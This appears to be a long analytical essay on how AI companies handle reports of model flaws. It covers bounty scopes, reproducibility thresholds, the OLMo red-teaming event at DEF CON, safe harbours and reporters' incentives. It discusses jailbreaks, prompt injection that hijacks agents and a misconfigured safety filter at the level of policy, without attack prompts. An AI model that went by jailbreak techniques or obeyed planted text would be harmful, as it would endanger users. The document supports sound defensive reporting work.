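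MoodBar appeared the first time a newcomer clicked "Edit". The newcomer could choose "happy", "sad" or "confused" and write a message of up to 140 characters, which volunteers answered. In 2012 its developers hid it from everyone who registered during two weeks in late June. In *MoodBar*, Ciampaglia and Taraborelli (2014) compared these newcomers with those who had registered in the preceding three weeks and found a small but statistically significant difference in retention (p = 0.01).

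MoodBar may not have caused all of the difference. People who register in late June may differ from those who register in early June, for instance because schools are closing for the summer. The difference also seems too large for MoodBar alone to explain. The reported test result implies a difference of about 0.016 standard deviations. If 3% of newcomers normally stay for six months, that is nearly 0.3 percentage points across the whole group. But probably no more than about 4% of newcomers sent a message, so MoodBar would have had to raise senders' chance of staying by about seven percentage points, several times the gain from a mentor's reply.

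The figures on individual replies aren't encouraging either. In an earlier group, people who sent a message and heard nothing made an average of 11.7 edits in their first 30 days. Those who got a reply but didn't mark it as useful made 9.6, and those who did made 27.8. Ciampaglia and Taraborelli take this as a sign that useful replies bring most of the benefit. However, newcomers have to come back to mark a reply, so the last group includes only people who had already returned.

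Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia* reports that users loved The Wikipedia Adventure, a game for newcomers, but that it had no effect on how much they took part afterwards. A company that judged its help for reporters by a satisfaction survey could wrongly conclude that the help was keeping them.

The Newcomer Homepage was by far the largest test. It raised the share of newcomers who made a first lasting edit within a day by roughly 0.6 percentage points, from a base of about 23%. It helped people who had registered only to read. Among those who had never edited before, the share rose from an estimated 3.8% to almost 6%. But 26% of all newcomers were in the middle of an edit when they registered, and the invitation to visit the homepage distracted some of them from finishing. The developers now show these people the invitation only after they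 save their edit. Retention did not differ after two weeks, in the second month or between the second and sixth months.

In the two programmes that seem to have worked, a person replied to what a particular newcomer had said. The Adventure and the suggested tasks on the Homepage gave newcomers ready-made material instead. The mentorship study fits this pattern. So do symbolic awards, which also come from a person and raised retention in an experiment. But the Homepage included a mentor too, so making a person available evidently isn't enough, perhaps because few newcomers asked anything.

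The programmes also reached different people. Warncke-Wang and colleagues, who ran the Homepage experiment, note that the Teahouse invited newcomers who had already shown some commitment, whereas the Homepage went to nearly everyone who opened an account. Help of any kind may work best for people who have already started. Four programmes are too few to separate these explanations, but a company running a reporting channel doesn't need to, since everyone who sends a report has already started and has said something that staff could answer.

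### What a 1.8-point gain would mean for a reporting channel

Suppose that 10,000 people a year report a flaw to an AI company for the first time, and that a reply affects whether they report again as much as it affects whether newcomers edit Wikipedia. The table shows how many more of them would report again if the company answered everyone. The gain is smaller the more people the company already answers.

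| Gain from a reply | If nobody gets a reply now | If a quarter get no reply now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points (main estimate) | 180 | 45 |
| 0.8 points (both groups counted from 48 hours after the question) | 80 | 20 |

At ten minutes each, 10,000 replies would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. If the replies raise the share of people who report again by 1.8 percentage points, that is about nine hours for each additional person. For a flaw that affects only 1% of users and 1% of reporters, about two of those additional people might encounter it. A company worried about such flaws might do better to reply first to people who describe an unusual use or write in a language it rarely receives reports in.

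Replies can also improve the reports a company already has. On Wikipedia, 17.4% of the newcomers who got an answer wrote back. If reporters did the same, 10,000 replies would bring in roughly 1,740 more messages. Some would contain the exact wording or missing screenshot that staff need to reproduce a flaw. These messages may help the company more than the 180 people who return.

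## What AI companies refuse, and how they decide

A company can refuse a report without looking at the evidence if its rules exclude that kind of problem. The parent who reported the wrong dose in Welsh could describe the error perfectly and still be refused because a bug bounty doesn't cover wrong answers. If a report is within scope, reviewers must decide whether the reporter has provided enough evidence, and they may disagree.

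### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) reviews the published reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products to see which problems the companies want to hear about. Ninety-six of the companies (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, not even an email address. Only 8% of companies that make AI models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data-science software.

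48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of these policies, 65% committed the company to a timetable for responding, compared with 31% of the policies that didn't mention AI. The table shows how often the policies put some common problems in or out of scope.

| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 |
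| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks an AI system) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |

Of the policies that mentioned each issue, 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks, 45% accepted harmful output and 14% accepted hallucination. (The paper also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but its counts don't support those figures.) The numbers are small, but they show clearly enough that companies readily accept reports that somebody can steal data or a model, and are much less willing to accept reports that the model gives people bad answers.

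Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) tell reporters how to submit AI problems, though eight only direct them to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" companies (44%) have a reporting policy that doesn't address AI. The remaining 103 (39%) are "restrictive". Only seven of these explicitly refuse AI reports, and the other 96 have no channel.

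A company may accept reports of a type of flaw that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had fixed prompt-injection flaws although they weren't in its policy. But a volunteer can't know in advance whether a company will accept such a report, and may not want to spend a spare hour finding out.

### How the rules compare with recorded incidents

Companies refuse reports of some of the problems that most often reach the public record. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 cases in the AI Incident Database involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of the cases and misinformation for 15%, but only about 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about these problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make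 a model err), which accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch. The database relies heavily on news reports, and reporters are more likely to cover a false claim by a chatbot than a security hole that engineers quietly closed. A company may also take complaints about content through a form or a button that the study didn't count. Even so, many of the failures that only a small group of users would notice, such as a mosque labelled as a church, are the kind that bounty programs are least likely to accept.

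To explain their exclusions, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the problem consistently. Four considered the risk low, and two said they couldn't patch the problem.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain the last of these reasons. A security hole needs a fix, whereas "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". For example, a model that writes persuasive letters for charities can also write them for swindlers. Google wouldn't want to remove the feature, so it adds protections against large-scale misuse. OpenAI similarly used to argue that problems with its models were unsuitable for bounties because engineers couldn't fix them directly.

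This is a good argument against paying for every example of a known weakness, since engineers may learn nothing new from the hundredth. It is a less convincing argument against accepting the reports at all. Even when a company can't yet fix a problem, it can count complaints to learn whether the problem is growing. Piao and colleagues similarly don't insist that bounties cover content safety, but they want companies to track such problems through dedicated channels.

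Google also excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That makes sense when the user is trying to misbehave, but some failures harm the user. Allan Brooks, for example, was harmed by a delusion that arose entirely in his own sessions.

### The rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

When Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies in August 2025, OpenAI was one of the eight companies that sent reports of AI problems to an unpaid channel. In March 2026 it opened a public safety bounty that pays for some of these reports. The bounty covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans. It excludes jailbreaks, as well as other breaches of OpenAI's content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety, such as getting the model to use rude language or give information that anyone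 could easily find with a search engine.

OpenAI does pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but only from people it has approved. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty on biological risks into a permanent private programme. Applicants state their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. To earn the full reward, they must find a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge OpenAI has set in advance, though it may pay a smaller amount for partial success. An ordinary user who got one alarming answer about a virus would have to report it some other way.

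Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks is also private and requires a non-disclosure agreement, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and other public sites. On the form for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic said it would contact people within seven days if their submission succeeded. It did not promise to contact people whose submissions failed, so they would have had to infer the result from not getting a reply.

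A newer programme concerns jailbreaks that get dangerous cybersecurity help from the model Claude Fable 5. Security researchers can submit them through HackerOne, and Anthropic has published a draft scale for judging how serious they are. Reviewers score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
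- how easily other people could discover it

The total gives a severity level from 0 to 4. If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

Reviewers may raise the level, but they may not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak has produced something exceptionally dangerous, even if the method is narrow or unreliable. Another is that Anthropic has no way to fix the weakness soon. OpenAI's rules work almost the other way round. For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only if there is a clear remedy. A problem that is hard to fix could therefore rank higher at Anthropic and earn nothing at OpenAI. (Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, though, and the company calls it an early draft.)

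Google set up a separate bounty for AI in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes its managers admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". The forum post lists what the bounty covers, including AI systems that take harmful actions or leak a user's private data, theft of a model's parameters, and attacks that manipulate another user's AI. Google won't pay for hallucinations or for getting a model to produce forbidden content. According to SecurityWeek, a single panel considers each report under both the security rules and the abuse rules, and pays whichever reward is higher. Reporters therefore don't lose money by misjudging which kind of problem they have found.

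The parent with the Welsh dosage error would probably get nothing from any of these bounties. Google would likely class the error as a hallucination, and Anthropic's bounties are for jailbreaks. OpenAI might consider it case by case if the parent could suggest a specific remedy.

### Which reports the 50% rule covers

OpenAI requires an attack to work at least half the time only when a third party's text makes a user's AI agent do something harmful or reveal the user's sensitive information. The company's announcement sets no percentage for other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information or problems with accounts. For harmful actions outside the named examples, the company asks for "plausible and material harm".

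The programme as a whole has a looser requirement. The forum post quotes OpenAI's rules as saying that issues must be "consistently reproducible", but OpenAI will accept a "partial or probabilistic" exploit with a serious result if the researcher shows that it wasn't a fluke. The post treats the 50% threshold as if it applied to the whole programme and calls it "far too high of a burden", which may be right for hijacked agents. It isn't clear whether the exception for serious results also covers agent hijacks that fall short of 50%.

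Companies have practical reasons for some such requirement. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one bad answer may be hard to reproduce. Engineers also can't tell whether a fix has worked if they never managed to produce the failure. In November 2026 OpenAI began paying bonuses for well-documented reports in its separate security programme. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the company's reasoning that a reliable demonstration isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and makes its impact clear.

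### How many tries a rare flaw needs

Suppose a flaw appears once in every 1,000 tries with the same prompt. A reporter has seen it once, and a member of staff wants to see it again. The formula for the chance of at least one report also applies to repeated tries. For a 95% chance of seeing the flaw again, 0.999^n must fall to 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 tries. The same formula gives the figures for other flaws.

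| How often the flaw appears | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 65% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1% |

The table shows why a 50% threshold appeals to busy reviewers, who can usually confirm a flaw that meets it in five tries. But if they close every report they can't reproduce in ten tries, they will miss 99% of the flaws that appear once in 1,000 tries.

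A flaw can appear in few conversations and still be easy to reproduce. Few people ask a chatbot about children's medicine in Welsh, but the chatbot may give the wrong dose nearly every time somebody does. Repeating the exact question would then easily reproduce the error, and the report would pass a 50% reproducibility threshold if one applied. Such a threshold excludes flaws that appear only occasionally even when someone repeats the same words. A company that wants to hear about rare failures therefore needs to know whether the situation is unusual or the model's response is erratic, which it can find out by running the reporter's prompt several times.

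An attack that hijacks AI agents can do a lot of damage even if it works inconsistently. If an attacker's text succeeds once in 1,000 tries and 200,000 agents read it, the attacker can expect about 200 victims. An attack that works half the time but reaches only 100 agents would have about 50. Under the 50% rule, a company would accept a report of the smaller attack and refuse a report of the larger one.

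### A threshold or a measured failure rate

A company could ask how often the failure occurs instead of setting a threshold. The reporter or the company would run the prompt a stated number of times and record every result. Three failures in 3,000 tries would suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340, but that is enough to rule out a one-off, and the company can multiply the rate by the number of people likely to be in the same situation. If there were no failures in 3,000 tries, the company could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, and could give the reporter that specific reason for closing the case.

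The count should leave out the failure that prompted the report. People report a failure because they have seen it, so including it would make every flaw look more common than it is.

A measured rate also keeps luck from deciding cases near the threshold. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many tries a reporter should make. With ten tries, an attack that really works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and passing the test, while one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of failing.

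The drawback is that this testing takes a lot of work. At a minute each, 3,000 tries would take a volunteer 50 hours. A company can automate the tries, but a person or another program still has to judge the answers, and the company can't do all this for every odd reply that users report. It could sort reports by potential harm and run the long tests only on the serious ones. Reporters would then need to send only the conversation and an explanation of what went wrong, which is about as much as anyone can expect from ordinary users.

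Anthropic's cybersecurity scale is a partial version of this approach. If a jailbreak produces many results and only an expert can tell which ones work, reviewers give it a lower score for what it adds to an attacker's abilities, but its unreliability doesn't disqualify the report.

### Few rewards and no published reasons

The forum post also complains about how little OpenAI's safety bounty has paid. By the time of writing, OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average reward over the previous three months was $250. Since that is also the minimum, every reward in those three months must have been $250.

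The post describes this as the result of a programme that started in July 2025, nearly a year earlier, but OpenAI's announcement is dated 25 March 2026 and says the public programme is launching "today". Piao and colleagues' finding that OpenAI still sent AI problems to an unpaid channel in August 2025 also supports the later date. OpenAI ran private bounties before then, but the one described in its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was a separate contest on biological and chemical risks, with applications from late August. If all six rewards came from the public programme, OpenAI paid about two a month, which is low but less damning than one every two months.

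The post's author thinks the most likely explanation for the six rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Alternatively, too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. Knowing how many reports OpenAI received would help to distinguish between these explanations. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone was taking part, while six from 2,000 would suggest that most reporters had misunderstood the rules or that reviewers were very strict.

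The post's best suggestion seems to be that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. A scope list may require that an agent's action cause "material harm" without specifying whether a deleted calendar entry would count. A one-sentence example could settle that and might save a volunteer a weekend's work. Publishing reasons would also let outsiders check whether the company applies its rules consistently.

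### The OLMo event at DEF CON

The fullest account of people reviewing reports of AI flaws comes from an event where the public could watch them. In August 2024, at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), some of whom sat on the review panel, describe the event from the panel's perspective in *To Err is AI*.

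Participants had to show that OLMo contradicted a claim in its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately made too ambitious. At first, they got little guidance beyond three criteria: whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could present only the failures.

The panel treated each report as a small scientific paper. It couldn't fully review all 200, so a report got closer attention only if it had passed quicker checks. Most were rejected at the first stage because the panel considered the flaw insignificant. Usually the participant had shown that a known kind of failure could happen once, but the panel wanted evidence that it happened systematically. It sent form replies for most of these early rejections, and its replies to reports rejected later tended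 to be more specific.

One typical participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "security engineer", sent in a series of single prompts that got harmful answers and was frustrated when the panel refused them. The panel changed its rules during the first day, partly because of submissions like his. It began paying $50 for an interesting single example and kept $500 for evidence of a more general failure. The engineer started to earn money, but so many people sent in single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of that day and required every jailbreak to meet the $500 standard.

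The engineer was frustrated again, since he had relied heavily on jailbreaks. The panel talked to him several times about what would count as better evidence, and he later won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, nearly a third of all the money paid out. The remaining $350 probably came from seven of the small bounties.

McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later move to a higher standard. They may be right, but this is one man's story, and he also had two days at a conference, reviewers in the same room and a prize to compete for. They don't report how many people gave up after a first refusal. If each report had one author, at least 295 of the 495 participants never submitted one.

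AI Village, which hosted the event, published a similar account by another participant, a software developer from Scotland who had never tried a bug bounty before. The developer found submitting a report "somewhat daunting". The reviewers considered the first version too simple and asked for more quantitative evidence. The developer added it, won a bounty and left "hooked" on looking for more. People who enjoyed an event are more likely to write about it. But when reviewers refused these two participants' reports, they explained what to do next, and the participants could ask them questions. Most people who fill in a form can't expect that much help.

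A "policy researcher" reported that OLMo's documentation could imply that the model was suitable for legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the point and changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. This was quicker than trying to remove the problem from the model, which engineers couldn't easily do, but it helps only people who read the documentation, and someone asking OLMo about an eviction notice probably won't.

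While processing the many jailbreak reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter in a more permissive way than expected, which made jailbreaks easier. Many reports reflected this fault directly or indirectly. A participant with one successful prompt could hardly have known about it, because the organisers hadn't told participants how the filter worked. This weakens the case for making every reporter prove that a failure is systematic, since sometimes only the company can see that, by combining many small reports.

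Even with clear criteria, the panel often had to make judgement calls. Some answers were harmful only if the user meant harm, and material that is illegal or taboo in one country may be acceptable in another. The panel could consult legal experts on the spot, and it thinks it coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. A company with hundreds of millions of users will get more varied reports, and its reviewers will need help with some of them. For example, a reviewer who can't read Welsh will need help to judge whether an answer in Welsh gives the wrong dose.

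### Whether similar reports get the same decision

AI companies don't publish enough decisions for outsiders to check whether they are consistent, but some security programmes do. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. Public reports may not be typical, so the 14% rejection rate is weak evidence about bug bounties in general.

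The researchers classified the reasons for rejecting one common type of report, which claims that a system reveals information it shouldn't. Some reports were spam, duplicates or claims that nobody could reproduce. But many of the reasons did not mean that the reporter was wrong. The problem might lie in another company's software or in a product outside the programme's scope. The information might be public anyway, or the company might have accepted the risk for convenience. In one case the reporter had found a real leak, but on a website the programme didn't cover. HackerOne labels such reports "informative", which leaves the reporter's reputation score unchanged. A "not applicable" label lowers the score by five points and a "spam" label lowers it by ten, while a report that leads to a fix raises it by seven.

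Zheng and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could predict the reviewers' decisions in this category. Given only the report, it was right 78% of the time. Adding the programme's list of products in and out of scope lowered its accuracy to 70%, while adding similar past reports, with reasons for any rejections, raised it to 89%. People and language models may learn differently, but the result fits the forum post's argument that reporters would learn more from examples with reasons than from scope lists.

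To look for inconsistency, the researchers used software to find pairs of reports that described essentially the same weakness but received different decisions. In 155 of the 259 pairs (60%), the reporter with the higher reputation score got the better result, and in 66 (25%) the reporter with the lower score did. The reporters in the other 38 pairs had equal scores. Excluding those ties, the higher-scoring reporter got the better result 70% of the time.

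This suggests that reputation helps, but there are other possible explanations. The two reports in a pair could concern different companies. In the paper's main example, a reporter with 8,342 points and one with 44 both reported that an attacker could trick visitors into clicking on something hidden. One company fixed the problem, the other replied that nothing sensitive could happen on its site, and both decisions may have been correct. Reputation also comes partly from past decisions, so a skilled reporter who chooses targets well will have both a high score and better results, even if reviewers never look at the score. Because the researchers kept only pairs with different decisions, the 259 pairs don't show how often similar reports are treated differently.

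Zheng and colleagues also examined reports that a trained program predicted reviewers would reject. Reviewers had accepted 59% of those from reporters with above-median reputations and 31% of the rest. The researchers interpret this as leniency towards trusted reporters. But the program used only the text, and experienced reporters may be right more often even when their reports are thin, so completely fair reviewers could produce the same gap. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, which seems right.

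If reviewers favour people they know, the bias would matter more for AI failures than for ordinary security holes, because the person best placed to notice a rare failure may be a first-time reporter with no reputation. Reputation can help an overloaded team decide what to read first, but a company could check whether it also affects the verdict. It could give a random sample of reports to a second reviewer with the reporters' names and histories hidden, and see whether newcomers do better than they did in the first review.

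## What reporting costs the reporter and what it earns

Fair reviewers help a company only if people think reporting is worth the trouble. The parent who reported the wrong dose in Welsh spent a few minutes and risked nothing. A researcher studying how often the chatbot gets doses wrong, and whether its rivals do too, may spend weeks, break several companies' terms of service and then fill in a separate form for each company. The rewards range from an on-screen thank-you to the $101,010 that Google began offering in 2024 for the most serious security flaws.

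### Finding a form and filling it in

Many AI researchers don't know about the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues found that even fewer knew of the organisations that coordinate reports between companies, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Researchers also complained that it was unclear whether they could stay anonymous or publish their findings, and who else would see a report.

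The 12 systems in the survey require very different amounts of work. These eight show the range (MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems):

| Reporting system | Compulsory fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| OpenAI's Report Content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
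| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

Only the three marked "Yes" accept anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to someone whose conversation reveals an illness, or who found the flaw while using an employer's account. But staff may have no way to ask an anonymous reporter for a missing detail or to say that they have fixed the flaw.

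Reporting takes more work when a flaw affects several companies. Researchers who had found such flaws repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often to use several systems. Someone who reports a flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne, to Google through its AI bounty and to OpenAI through the Report Content form must complete 19 to 23 required fields, many of them for the same information. A volunteer might reasonably stop after the first report. The other two companies may then never learn of the flaw, because there is little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

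### One form for several companies

FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to replace this repetition with a single report. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that reporters wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, their own software or other companies' products. An engineer who knows only that "Claude" gave a bad answer may test the wrong version and conclude that nothing is wrong.

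The form adjusts its length to suit both sides. Answers to the opening yes-or-no questions determine which later ones appear, so a reporter who thinks nobody could misuse the flaw isn't asked about attackers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter with more time can fill in up to 30. Once the reporter has named a product, the form displays the company policies that the flaw may break and suggests where to send the report. It then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. The system keeps no copy by default, and the reporter can either just download the file or choose recipients from a list of dozens of companies, agencies and databases.

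This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. A reporter in a hurry will probably complete the six compulsory fields and stop, and Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to write back for more details. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports. In early trials, security researchers used it to report real flaws they had already found, which exposed smaller problems, such as questions with no "unknown" option. Even if a reporter sends a report to five companies at once, none of them has to reply.

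### Bans and lawsuits

Looking for flaws often means doing what a company's rules forbid. To learn whether a chatbot will help write a fraudulent email, somebody has to ask it for one, and the request looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or a swindler. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues in a policy brief that AI companies often block safety research by setting restrictive terms of service or suspending researchers who report flaws. A suspended researcher loses access to the tool and perhaps to the conversations that would have proved the flaw. Even rare suspensions could deter people, because nobody can be sure beforehand how a company will classify a test.

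The law is also unclear. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, for instance, isn't obviously doing security research. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

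A safe harbour is a company's promise not to pursue people who test its systems in good faith. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else brings a claim against them. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also commits companies to not reporting these researchers.

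The protection has gaps. It covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tries one jailbreak on five companies' chatbots is fully protected only if all five have adopted it. The researcher must also report the work while the company's programme is active. HackerOne advises people to ask about borderline conduct before they start, so a volunteer could spend a free weekend waiting for an answer. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but names no company that had adopted the new promises. A company that adopts them must still keep its automatic systems from banning the people it has promised to protect.

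AI companies also have their own policies. OpenAI says it values the input of "hackers acting in good faith" and encourages responsible research into vulnerabilities. It also vets and selects some outside researchers for a red-teaming network, whose members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, protects testing done only to find a reportable vulnerability, and researchers may do no more than is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists. That limit is sensible for a hole in a database, where every further intrusion might expose somebody's data, but it fits rare AI failures badly because a researcher may need thousands of tries to show how often one occurs. Adding a sentence that allows repeated harmless tests would solve this problem.

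Most ordinary users don't need a safe harbour, because they come across flaws during normal use. The people who deliberately look for flaws bear the risk, and they are also the most likely to know whether a flaw is a fluke.

### Promises of secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic have a good reason to require non-disclosure agreements in their private bounties for biological jailbreaks, because a published technique for getting help with a biological weapon could do great harm. But depending on its terms, an agreement may prevent someone whose report the company rejected from asking other experts whether the company was right, or from warning the public.

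A company can keep a method secret and still credit the person who found it. For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI offers to credit reporters by name or alias in the notices it publishes. It could presumably do the same for jailbreaks, leaving out the method. Under Anthropic's general disclosure policy, researchers should not tell anyone about a vulnerability without notifying the company, but the company says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. A delay hurts the reporter much less than permanent silence if engineers can fix the flaw, but it could be very long if nobody knows how.

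### Disturbing material and stress

Some testers have to read or look at the material they are trying to prevent. Models that generate pictures and video are particularly prone to producing sexual images of children. These images carry the greatest legal danger, since it can be illegal to keep them even as evidence. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about this on its form, though Google directs people to a separate route for illegal content.

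Much less is known about how the work affects the people who do it. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence from computer security. Nine of the 24 bug hunters interviewed said uncertainty about payment caused them stress. A hunter can work for weeks and find nothing, or find a flaw a day after somebody else. One called such periods "kind of depressing". Four kept a full-time job for financial stability, and three coped by taking breaks.

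This study of bug hunters is only a rough guide to the wellbeing of AI red teamers. Volunteers who don't depend on the money avoid the most common worry, but some face another, which is exposure to disturbing material. None of the 54 benefits, problems and other considerations in the study concerned such material, which bug hunters seldom see. Someone who spends an evening getting a chatbot to describe child abuse is in a position more like a content moderator's. Until there is better evidence, a company that organises such testing would be wise to let volunteers choose their subjects and stop whenever they like.

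### What draws bug hunters and what drives them away

Akgul and colleagues first asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their work, then asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors. They didn't average the ratings, because the step from "moderately" to "very" important may not equal the step from "very" to "extremely". Instead they looked only at which of two factors each person had rated higher, and from these comparisons estimated a "worth", π, for every factor. The probability that a hunter prefers factor j to factor k is then

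π_j / (π_j + π_k)

The table shows the worth of some benefits and challenges. Numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Benefit | Worth | Challenge | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | Slow or missing replies | 0.130 |
| Learning | 0.170 | Disappointing decisions or rewards | 0.120 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | Unclear scope | 0.082 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | Duplicates | 0.078 |
| Helping to make others secure | 0.062 | Stress and uncertainty | 0.062 |
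| Reputation | 0.048 | Rude or difficult managers | 0.044 |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 0.013 | Legal threats | 0.028 |

Bug hunters value money most, but only slightly more than learning. By the formula, a hunter would choose money over learning 53% of the time and over reputation 80% of the time. Getting no reply ranks as their biggest challenge, well above rudeness, which fits the evidence from Wikipedia and Linux that tone matters less than one might expect. Five of the 24 interviewees recalled programmes that had not answered at all. Two said they sometimes didn't report a possible flaw because they expected an argument about scope, so companies lose at least some reports without knowing it.

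Hunters rate a safe harbour highly but worry little about legal threats, probably because they avoid companies that might sue. Sixteen interviewees considered bounties without a safe harbour risky, and six said they wouldn't take part in one. The sample also leaves out people who were too frightened to start.

Hunters rely heavily on published reports to learn how others approach a problem. Eighteen interviewees had learned from reports that companies made public. Non-disclosure agreements therefore also deprive the next reporter of an example. Akgul and colleagues also found that companies can ease disappointment over duplicates with a simple step, adding the hunter to the original report. Four hunters said this let them see that the company was telling the truth, even though they earned nothing. An AI company could likewise show the Welsh-speaking parent the earlier report, with the first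 reporter's personal details removed.

Bounties naturally matter to people who chose to hunt for them, so the order of motives may be quite different among people who report a chatbot's mistakes. The respondents were also overwhelmingly male and mostly under 30. Few made a lot of money from bounties, though. Of the 115 who disclosed their yearly earnings, 33 made less than $999, which is so little for a regular hobby that they were close to volunteering.

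### What higher rewards bought Google

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main security bounty, the first substantial increase since 2013. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum in the lowest category stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. It covers 957 distinct flaws reported by 487 people, excluding duplicates and anything found through special events or grants.

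| Flaws found per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Flaws in the most sensitive systems | about 0.3 | about 3.3 |

The total number of flaws reported rose by 37%, while the average reward rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of about 0.21, so doubling the average reward would go with roughly a fifth more flaws. Each month, Google paid out about $148,000 more and received reports of 13 more flaws, or some $11,500 for each additional one. That overstates the price of an ordinary flaw, because a larger share of the later ones were serious.

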